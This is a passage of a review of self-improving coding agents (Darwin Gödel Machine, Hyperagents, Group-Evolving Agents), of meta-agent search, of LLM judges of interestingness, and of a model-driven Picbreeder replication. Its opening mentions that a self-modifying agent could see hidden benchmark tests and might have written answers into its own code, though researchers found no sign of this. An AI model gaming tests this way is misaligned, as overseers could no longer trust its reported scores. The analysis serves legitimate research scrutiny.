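The changes were sensible and not very surprising. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines, replace a particular piece of text and try again if a solution had changed only the tests. In the SWE-bench runs, the model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, so an agent could in principle have written answers into its own code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they read the changes.

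Transfer between benchmarks is also evidence against memorised answers. The agent found on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one found on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original agent's 20.0%. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside the SWE-bench agent, it scored 59.5%, against 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. But with two other models, the Polyglot agent beat the original by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points, which is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' claim that its improvements generalise across models.

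An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which values an agent by the performance of its whole *clade*, meaning the agent and its descendants. A mediocre agent with excellent descendants can therefore count as valuable. This is closer to the idea of a stepping stone than counting children is, but a benchmark still determines which agents are excellent.

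### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes the step that reads the logs and suggests improvements. It also relies on testing agents on programming, the same skill they need to improve themselves. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limits by putting two parts into one editable program. The *task agent* does the work, and the *meta agent* rewrites the program, including its own code. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed in the main experiments.

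They compared this system with the original Darwin Gödel Machine on two kinds of task. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In reward design, it had to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search used walking as the training task, and the held-out test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs:

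| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The scores of zero for paper review make the progress look greater than it was, because the starting agent's answers were in the wrong format and random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no decisions right. Hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant in either task. The more convincing result is that Hyperagents did at least as well without anyone adapting it. On Polyglot it reached 26.7%, below the original system's 30.7%, though it also started lower.

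To find out whether the system had learned how to improve agents in general, Zhang and colleagues moved its products to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much the best new task agent improved:

| What they carried over | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
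| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which had acquired a program for tracking scores across generations and a memory for written conclusions. According to one stored note, generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such transfer, with a median gain of zero.

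This is the best evidence that any of these systems has improved its way of improving. But part of the gain again comes from getting the answer format right, which the original meta agent usually failed to do within 50 rounds. After 200 rounds, a complete search that started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not significantly different from the 0.640 reached by one that started with the transferred agents. The earlier experience seems to provide a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it leads to better final results. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

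### Evolving groups and evaluators

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful discovery in one lineage does not help the others. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *Group-Evolving Agents* by basing evolution on a population instead of a single parent. Each round, they select two agents and give both a shared record of the pair's past code changes, attempted solutions, logs and test results. Each agent then produces a child, using what the other has learned.

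The method selects for novelty more directly than the Darwin Gödel Machine does. It describes each agent by a list of ones and zeros that records which tasks it solved. An agent's novelty is its average cosine distance to the four agents with the most similar lists, as in novelty search, and the program ranks agents by

$$\text{score}_i=\alpha_i\sqrt{\text{novelty}_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is again the benchmark score. An agent that solves 60% of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.18. One that solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20, so it ranks higher. Two agents with completely different code count as identical if they solve the same tasks.

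Weng and colleagues report a score of 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for a search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents with the same language models. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. The rise from 20.0% at the start of the SWE-bench run is less informative, because they switched to a stronger language model for the last third of the run. Their method differs from the comparison search in both shared experience and selection for novelty, so the results do not show how much novelty contributed.

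The four systems use interestingness quite differently:

| System | What the designing model has to do | Which agents the archive keeps | How the search picks what to build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Propose interestingly new agents that score well | All that it tests | The designing model sees the whole archive with scores |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Make one general improvement to coding ability | Those that can still edit code | By score, favouring agents with few children |
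| Hyperagents | Change any part of the program | All that it tests | By score, favouring agents with few children |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Improve each agent using the group's experience | Those that run and can do basic coding | By score and novelty of the solved tasks |

Of the four methods, only Meta Agent Search explicitly uses a model's idea of what is interesting. None uses such a judgement to decide which tested agents stay in the archive. All four borrow the archive and stepping stones from open-ended search, but they still optimise for performance on a fixed benchmark.

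The Red Queen Gödel Machine loosens that last restriction by letting the evaluators evolve too. In biology, the Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must keep adapting to keep up with each other. Evolving evaluators could keep a search going after its agents had mastered the original tests. But scores from different stages would be hard to compare, and agents and evaluators might drift together towards something nobody wanted. Researchers would therefore still need a fixed held-out test to tell whether the agents had improved.

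### A test of whether the search learns

All of these methods assume that earlier designs help the search find better ones. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this for searches like Meta Agent Search. They used the same four benchmarks and changed only what the designing model could see. One version showed it all the earlier agents, as Hu and colleagues had done. A second always showed it just the seven starting agents, so each new design was an independent attempt. A third showed it the seven best agents so far. El and colleagues then took the agent with the highest training score from each search and tested it on new questions. The results are averages over three runs:

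| What the designing model saw | Reading | Mathematics | General knowledge | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier agents | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the starting agents | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best agents | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |
| No search (best starting agent) | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |

All three searches found better agents on average than the ones they started with. But the standard version, which showed the designing model everything, did worse than the version that showed it none of the search's discoveries. Most of that gap comes from mathematics, where scores varied a lot between runs, so more history may not be harmful in general. It is safer to conclude that the accumulated archive brought no visible benefit. El and colleagues say that showing only the best agents improves performance. This version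 did do better than showing everything, but on the test questions it did no better than independent attempts.

One possible explanation is the instruction to be interestingly new. A designing model that is shown every earlier agent and told to propose something different may avoid designs that already work. The version given all earlier agents did produce many weak ones. In mathematics, its 15 best averaged 22.4 on the training questions, compared with 39.8 for independent attempts. A long prompt full of mediocre examples could have had the same effect, and El and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

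They also checked whether the designs behaved differently enough to complement each other. If one agent was good at algebra and another at geometry, a user could send each question to the right one. But the agents' results on individual questions were fairly similar, especially when the search built on its best agents. Independent attempts produced the sets of agents with the most questions answered correctly by at least one agent.

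Cosine similarity, the measure of likeness, makes good agents look more alike than weak ones. If two agents each answer 90% of the questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their expected similarity is about 0.9. For two agents at 30%, it is about 0.3. El and colleagues acknowledged this bias and found similar trends with a second measure, the number of questions on which two agents' results differ. That measure also depends on accuracy, since two agents that are nearly always right cannot differ often. The same bias affects the novelty score in Group-Evolving Agents, where weaker agents tend to look more novel.

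Finally, El and colleagues calculated when a search pays for itself. Suppose an existing agent costs 5 cents per question and is right half the time, so a correct answer costs 10 cents. A $300 search finds an agent that costs 5.6 cents per question and is right 80% of the time, so a correct answer costs 7 cents. The saving of 3 cents per correct answer repays the $300 after 10,000 correct answers. If the new agent instead costs 8 cents per question, a correct answer still costs 10 cents, and the search never pays for itself.

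In the experiments, the agents that the searches designed generally cost more to run than the starting agents. Only the searches with independent attempts broke even, and only on the reading and general knowledge benchmarks, after about 15,000 questions. This break-even calculation suits tasks where someone can easily recognise a wrong answer and try again. Where a mistake is expensive, a more accurate agent could be worth paying for after far fewer questions.

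### Whether newer systems answer these findings

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies one parent at a time, Group-Evolving Agents shares the records of two, and a hyperagent can look through files of earlier results and write its own summary. Because these newer systems do not paste the whole archive into a prompt, they might avoid the problem that El and colleagues found. Editing a large program also seems more likely to benefit from gradual accumulation than writing a short one in a single attempt.

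However, neither the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments nor the main Hyperagents experiments test whether a long lineage of agents is better than many fresh attempts. That would require a comparison with a search that makes every new agent directly from the original one. Their version without an archive always builds on the latest agent, so one bad change can spoil every agent after it. Beating that version shows only that being able to return to earlier agents is useful. The strongest indirect evidence for long lineages is the transfer test in Hyperagents, where a meta agent with accumulated experience did far better than an inexperienced one.

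Group-Evolving Agents responds most directly to the finding about diversity, since it selects agents that solve unusual combinations of tasks. But Weng and colleagues use that diversity to breed better agents and still judge the result by its best agent. The controller in Habitats, which switches between 15 policies, is closer to what El and colleagues meant by asking whether agents could complement each other.

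Cost is harder to judge because programming tasks are expensive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350. If that held for both the original and final agents, each solved task would cost about $29 with the original and $12 with the final one. The $22,000 search would then pay for itself after roughly 1,300 solved tasks. In practice it would take longer, because the better agents cost more to run.

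But the original agent was deliberately basic. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same language model, slightly more than the agent that the search found. Anyone who could have used OpenHands had no financial reason to pay for the search. Automated design is easier to justify where no good human design exists yet, or where the result of one search can be reused with several later models, though the evidence for such reuse is still mixed.

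## Do models and people find the same things interesting?

Anyone who lets a language model decide what is worth keeping, as OMNI does, relies on an argument with four steps:

1. People write about what interests them and what bores them.
2. A model absorbs these judgements during pretraining, its initial training on broad data.
3. A suitable prompt brings them out again.
4. The judgements still hold for things unlike the training data.

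Zhang and colleagues explicitly argued only that people write about their interests and that models absorb this. Open-ended search depends most on the last step, which is also the least tested, because its purpose is to produce things that nobody has written about yet. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that large studies of model judges have mostly used ideas that people wrote.

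### What people leave unwritten

People write about only some of what interests them. Scientists publish far more about effects they found than about effects they looked for and didn't find, and much of what they know about dead ends stays in notebooks and conversations.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a similar gap in what models produce. They gave 26 language models the background and open question from recent scientific preprints and asked for hypotheses. The preprints' authors rarely predicted that an expected effect would be absent (in 0.8% of preprints), and every model did so even less often. For 90.6% of the preprints with such a prediction, no model made one. The comparison is not entirely even, since the authors may have had preliminary results. Models without chat training did not consistently do better, so the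 gap probably doesn't come mainly from training models to please users. A judge with the same gap might undervalue an artifact that is interesting because something fails to happen.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Mathematics is a good place to test whether models have absorbed people's preferences, because mathematicians leave records of which results they put forward. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff used Mathlib, a large collaborative library of mathematics in which a computer has checked every proof. Gangloff looked at 237,115 theorems and at three ways in which people single some of them out:

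- **Marked:** contributors list the theorem among the main results of its file (3,205 theorems).
- **Listed:** the theorem is on one of four lists, such as 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate course (414 theorems).
- **Named:** the library's notes call it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

Gangloff compared two ways of predicting these choices. The first was a formula that weighted 15 features a program can measure as soon as a theorem has been proved, including the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the length of the chain of earlier results the proof relies on. Gangloff set the weights by logistic regression and tested them on files not used to set them. The second was a language-model judge that rated, from 0 to 9, how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. Gangloff hid the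 theorems' names from the judge and did not train it on people's choices.

The score is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out ranks above a randomly chosen one that they did not. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose a formula gives two singled-out theorems 9 and 4 points, and three ordinary ones 7, 3 and 2. The singled-out theorem has more points in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Gangloff compared theorems only with others in the same field of mathematics.

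| Ranked by | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| How much later proofs used the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combination did best, so the features and the judge each capture something the other misses. Adding later use to the features made almost no difference, which is encouraging for automated search because it has to judge a theorem before anyone has used it. But main results are rare, so even with an AUROC of 0.783 they would be hard to pick out. In a field with 10,000 unmarked theorems, about 2,200 would on average rank above a marked one.

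The features had an unfair advantage in this comparison, since many of them describe the proof, which the judge had not seen. Gangloff therefore showed the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems:

| Ranked by (about 24,000 theorems) | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 features | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.812 |
| Judge shown the statement and the proof | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.794 |
| Features and judge together | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.835 |

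The judge now roughly tied with the features on marked and named theorems and did better on listed ones. It did clearly better than them in ordinary research papers, where a program cannot easily trace what a proof depends on.

Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on listed theorems to knowledge of the *canon*, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. If the judge had merely recognised famous statements, its lead should have been largest on the lists of landmark theorems, and it should also have led on named results. Instead, its lead was about the same on every list, including the undergraduate course, and it did slightly worse than the features on named results. The evidence for this deficit is thin, because only one of the paper's two estimates (0.023, but not 0.018) is clearly different from zero. Recognising well-known results is also hard to separate from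 knowing the canon. Either way, a newly discovered theorem is not in the canon yet, so a search for new theorems could not count on this part of the judge's advantage.

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, and Gangloff checked the results with Llama-3.1-70B. Both are open-weight models from 2024. Current models are far stronger at mathematics and would probably do better.

### Shared and individual taste

Gangloff also asked whether the contributors, the makers of lists and the people who name theorems value the same features. One model gave all three groups a common set of weights and allowed each group small deviations. With the common weights alone, the AUROC was 0.758 for marked theorems, 0.829 for listed ones and 0.822 for named ones. For marked theorems, the common weights therefore keep

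$$\frac{0.758-0.5}{0.783-0.5}\approx 91\%$$

of the above-chance signal. The figures for listed and named theorems are 99% and 98%. The common weights favour a theorem whose proof is long for its statement, rests on a long chain of earlier results and draws on several fields.

The 91 to 99% figures cover only preferences that the 15 features can express, and Gangloff fitted the common weights partly to the choices of the same group, so the figures do not mean that mathematicians share that much of their taste. When Gangloff fitted the weights only to named theorems and used them to rank marked ones, they kept about 73% of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.706.

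Giving each field of mathematics its own weights made the predictions worse, perhaps only because each field has less data. But individual mathematicians do have their own tastes. For about 500 prolific authors, Gangloff looked at which of their results they stated in the introductions to their papers. Two estimates of an author's deviations from the common weights, each made from half of the author's papers, had an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field. However, taking an author's taste into account raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

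The common weights partly carried over to other libraries. In Metamath, they ranked the theorems on a list of 100 famous results almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.769 against 0.778). They did worse than chance (0.416) on results with names that did not come from a person. Most of these results were elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which probably have names because people need to refer to them often.

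That example raises the question of whether being singled out measures interest. Gangloff argues that it is a reasonable stand-in, because it reflects decisions mathematicians made and because the distortions differ between groups. A well-known author's theorem is more likely to get a name, and a course may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class, but neither should affect what contributors list as the main results of a file. Gangloff accepts that people can overlook an interesting lemma buried in a long proof, and that the records don't include the reasons for a choice. The choices seem closer to importance than to interest, since a strange result that leads nowhere could fascinate people without being anybody's main theorem. The same seems true of the judge's prompt, which is about significance.

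### Asking people directly

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate mathematical problems. The 18 problems were mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. Each person thought about ten of them for at least a minute each, then rated how interesting and how difficult they were from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

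Mishra and colleagues measured agreement with $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's average ratings account for. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When they split the people into two random halves, the average $R^2$ between the halves was 0.72, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. However, one of the 18 problems was "What is 28 + 13?", which would have made agreement easier.

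The models were less like people in other respects:

- **Spread:** people disagreed with each other much more than a model's repeated answers did. Matching a model's ratings to people's would mean moving them by 12 to 22 points on average, compared with 9.5 between two halves of the people. Pooling the answers of several different models brought this down to about 9.
- **Difficulty:** a person's ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related, with an average $R^2$ of 0.47. For the reasoning models it was about 0.9 or higher, so they may have been rating something close to difficulty under another name.
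- **Reasons:** 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much various reasons mattered to them, such as an elegant problem statement. Their answers covered the whole scale, whereas most models gave only one or two different answers per reason, even over 50 attempts.

A search that uses one model as its judge may therefore capture the average person's preferences fairly well but lose the variety between people. On Picbreeder, that variety let one visitor continue from an image that another had ignored.

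### How much the prompt matters

A model may have learned how people judge ideas and still not give those judgements when prompted. In the study by Bao and colleagues, 5,259 scientists provided usable ratings of hypotheses that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. Three models rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale. The scientists scored weak ideas harshly, while the models scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the range. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

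Most of these studies are about novelty, which is only part of interestingness. The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as strongly on its perceived probability as on its perceived novelty.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same preference for middling scores in six commercial models. The benchmark, from *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), contains 1,381 research ideas that experts rated for novelty from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4. Their best macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives all five ratings equal weight, was 17.1 out of 100. Yet their written explanations included roughly 60 to 80% of the points the experts made.

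To see whether the models contained better information than their answers showed, Schopf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from the internal numbers of nine open-weight models. This raised macro-F1 to between 20.0 and 25.2, on average 22.3% better than the best alternative method for each model. The result suggests that prompting is part of the problem. It is weaker evidence that the models already had good judgement, because the classifier learned from the experts' ratings and even its best score was low.

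Small changes in wording can also reverse a judge's verdict. Sternlicht and colleagues took conference submissions whose reviewers agreed that they were original, and paired each with either an unoriginal submission or an idea generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, they told the judge that reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel, and asked which one. In another, they asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with a generated idea, this changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. This instability is real even if some of the researchers' labels are wrong, because two different verdicts on one pair cannot both be right. The researchers counted ties as errors, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect indecision. Longer reasoning and access to related papers helped little.

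Training on people's ratings may work better than prompting. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. On new pairs in biology, it picked the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time, whereas prompted models that compared pairs directly were right 53 to 61% of the time across all fields. They note that conference reviewers agree with each other on only 61% of pairs, but those reviewers were comparing whole papers, so the figures are only loosely comparable. A model trained this way also learns the tastes of the period when the ratings were made, so it would need new ratings as a field changes.

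### Judging things unlike the training data

Judges seem to work well on material that is merely recent. Gangloff tested the judge on 1,418 papers posted after its release, measuring how well it separated results stated in the introductions from other results in the same papers. The AUROC was 0.702, slightly higher than the 0.674 for older papers, so the judge was not relying on memory of the papers. But mathematicians wrote the new papers much as they wrote the old ones.

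Model-generated material is a harder test, and closer to what an open-ended search has to judge. Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems, removed the invalid ones and asked 30 new participants to rate some of the rest. People found many of these problems interesting, but even the judge that agreed with them best had a correlation of only 0.336 ($R^2$ of about 0.11), which could be due to chance. Judges that had agreed well with people on the earlier competition problems did not agree better than the other judges here. The test was small and had no deliberately dull problem to make agreement easier, so the true drop in agreement may be smaller than the measured one.

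The evidence on research ideas is mixed. In the study by Sternlicht and colleagues, judges generally did worse at comparing two ideas if one was generated. When they rated one idea at a time, all six did about as well on generated ideas as on people's, or better. The prompt's warning not to give credit for trivial combinations of known methods seems to explain part of this. Without it, every judge did worse at comparing pairs that included a generated idea.

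Other studies suggest that model judges overrate generated ideas. In the study by Bao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 gave models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists did not rate both kinds blind, so this does not prove the models wrong. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) describes a blind test in which experts compared research questions from real papers with the best of five from GPT-5.5. The experts strongly disagreed with the model judges about which questions were less obvious. They noted that many generated questions imitated the way researchers describe a gap in knowledge but were less original. A search that keeps whatever such a judge rates highly could fill its archive with ideas that only sound new.

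Gangloff's hardest test was to pick out a theorem from close variants of itself. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions and generalisations of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, and a computer checked that the variants were true. The judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, against 26% for a random choice. The 15 features did better only because some of them used the text just before the theorem, which was written to lead up to it. The original is not necessarily the best version, since a generalisation may be more useful. Still, a search that works by small mutations has to choose between close variants thousands of times, and in most groups the judge ranked a variant above the version that mathematicians had kept.

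The judge did worst on definitions. Its AUROC for predicting which definitions contributors had listed as a file's main ones was 0.549, barely above chance. The best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.677, was how much later work used the definition, and nothing in a definition's form helped predict that use. Mathematicians seem to value a definition mainly for the theorems it makes possible, so definitions are good examples of stepping stones. Gangloff suggests that an automated explorer should keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it leads to. OMNI-EPIC instead discards a task as soon as the model rates it uninteresting, so it could lose a stepping stone before any agent has tried to build on it.

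## When models do all the selecting in Picbreeder

In an open-ended search, the judge makes thousands of decisions, and each one affects which items it judges next. A judge can therefore agree with people on almost every item and still lead a long search to results that people would not have reached.

Suppose a judge is slightly biased towards mushrooms. Given a mushroom and an equally good picture of something else, it picks the mushroom 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A test with 100 such pairs would probably miss this, because chance alone moves the result by about five points. But 52.4% means odds of 1.1 to 1, and the odds multiply if each round's pictures descend from the previous round's picks. If mushrooms make up 1% of the pictures at the start, the odds of finding one after $r$ rounds are

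$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.1^{\,r}$$

Mushrooms then make up about 54% of the pictures after 50 rounds and 99% after 100. An archive slows this down by keeping the older pictures available, but only if the judge goes back to them.

Random scoring errors also add up, because a program that keeps the highest-scoring of several candidates tends to keep one that got a lucky score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it would not correct a consistent preference for mushrooms.

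Choosing in Picbreeder is also hard because the images in a generation are often slight variations on the same parents. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers. Model judges' scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, since correlations shrink when the items differ less. Even so, a judge's agreement with people on a mixed set of items is weak evidence of how it will choose between near-copies.

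Small biases can accumulate even without selection. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes a loop in which one model draws a picture from a text, another describes the picture, and the first draws from the new description. Each chain repeated this 100 times. One began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library and ended in a luxurious red room. All 700 chains drifted towards a few stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses and gothic cathedrals, and making the descriptions more random did not prevent this. Hintze and colleagues count 12 scenes, but the number depends on how the results are grouped. The models were also fairly old, and stories or drawings that people pass along a chain drift towards familiar forms too.

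### Replacing the users

Earle and colleagues tested this on a real open-ended search. They rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human users with *vision-language models* (language models that also accept images), mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An agent's session works much like a visit to the original website. The agent sees 100 images from the archive and either branches from one or asks for a new random population. It breeds from sets of 15 images for 20 generations, then must publish one image and give it a title. A run has 2,000 sessions, so it ends with 2,000 images. Earle and colleagues repeated each run with six random seeds and compared the results with 9,758 images that people had published.

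An agent first sees 100 images in five groups of 20: the top-rated, the best-rated recent ones, the most branched, the latest and a random sample. After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rates some of the archive from 1 to 5. Picbreeder's original home page had similar groups, but here 60 of the 100 images depend directly on the same model's earlier ratings or branching choices, so any bias feeds back into the search.

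The replication differs from the original in at least two important ways. Earle and colleagues prompted their agents to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects", although they describe the agents as working "without explicit objectives". Picbreeder's users could click on whatever they liked. Earle and colleagues also fixed the length of the sessions, because agents that could choose when to stop tended to publish minor variations of one image in quick succession. Users' sessions on Picbreeder averaged 22 generations, but half lasted 11 or fewer and the longest lasted 765. The agents could not stop early or pursue a promising shape for hundreds of generations in one session.

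### Four ways to score an archive

Earle and colleagues used four measures:

- **Semantic recall** is about recognisable objects. For each of the 1,824 object names, the program finds the archive image that an image-text model places closest to that name. The score is the average closeness.
- **Visual coverage** is about how different the images look. The program picks 100 images whose embeddings are far apart, then draws equal spheres around them and enlarges these until every image in the archive lies inside one. The score is the radius.
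- **Semantic coverage** is the same calculation applied to captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro describes each image in one sentence, and a text model turns the sentences into embeddings.
- **Tree balance** is about lineages. It is high when descendants are spread evenly across the branches of the family tree, and low when the agents keep branching from a few favourites.

Higher scores are better for the first three measures. The paper defines semantic recall using a distance, which would make lower scores better, but higher is better in its results table and figures. The numbers only make sense that way, since a cosine distance of 0.09 would mean that the typical object name had an almost perfect match. For tree balance, neither higher nor lower is simply better, because choosing at random gives the most balanced trees. It is more useful to compare each run with the human value.

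| Who selected | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Default model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model with a thousand prompted personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The default agents closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between random choice and people on semantic recall. On the two coverage measures, they scored only slightly higher than random choice, and the differences are within the margin of error. The model steered well towards recognisable objects, as its prompt asked, but added almost no measurable variety. Earle and colleagues do not state whether the human scores come from all 9,758 images or only the first 2,000. If they used all of them, people had an advantage, because a larger archive has more chances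 to match each object name.

The low tree balance shows that the model kept returning to the same parents. Earle and colleagues compare two lineages that ended in a car. The published images in the human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model's lineage went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car. According to the interactive version of the study, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the model named the first three images "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat" and "Dashboard View", so its lineage was already about cars by the second image. This is only one pair, chosen by the researchers, but it fits the other results.

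Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a post from one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that people are better than models at recognising a lucky accident and turning it into something new. That may be true, but the experiment does not isolate this ability, because the instruction to make familiar objects and the fixed sessions could also have produced smaller leaps.

### Noise, memory and personalities

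Earle and colleagues changed three parts of the system, one at a time, to see what would make the agents more like people. They replaced some of the model's choices with random ones (noise), changed how many earlier turns it had access to (memory), or gave the agents different personalities. The default had no noise, no personalities and a memory of one earlier turn.

| Version | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
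|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Each choice random with probability 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of ten turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Memory of the whole session, with a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Ten personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| A hundred personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |

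Without noise, the archives often contained dozens of trivial variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. This is *mode collapse*, in which a search or a model's output narrows to a few repeated forms. Moderate noise reduced the repetition without lowering semantic recall, though the images tended to be less sharp. More noise made them less recognisable. Even with noise, the agents kept branching from their favourites, and tree balance rose only slightly. When every choice within a session was random but the model still chose what to branch from and rated the archive, semantic recall was 0.082, slightly above the 0.080 for a completely random search.

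Memory had an irregular effect. With no memory, agents kept publishing copies of the same image, presumably because they could not tell that they were repeating themselves. Remembering one earlier turn prevented much of this, but remembering ten made things worse again, and semantic recall did no better than random choice. Several of these runs filled up with near-photographic pictures of the top of a soda can. In one, every image on the top-rated list was a can lid with a perfect rating of 5.00. Later agents then saw those lids listed as good images to branch from, which is the feedback loop described above.

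Variety recovered when agents could see the whole session, including the archive sample from its start. But Earle and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell these agents not to publish anything redundant or boring, so the recovery may be due to that instruction and not to the longer memory.

A language model wrote 1,000 short personality descriptions, such as "You are searching for the specific yellow of a lemon rind," and each session used one at random. With ten personalities, the images looked slightly less varied than with the default, apparently because each agent found its own kind of image in the archive and made more of it. One agent looking for the dry red of terracotta published a large set of almost identical red squares. A hundred or a thousand personalities worked much better. Earle and colleagues suggest that with so many personalities, an agent rarely finds its own kind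 of image among the 100 it sees, so it has to start from another agent's. That would resemble how people used Picbreeder, but Earle and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Patterns that fool the measures

The runs with a thousand personalities had higher average semantic coverage than people (0.734 against 0.730), but the difference is much smaller than the margin of error, so they at best matched people. More importantly, 10 to 20% of the patterns in these archives were uninterpretable. These patterns were mostly grey and very busy, and hardly ever appeared in the other versions.

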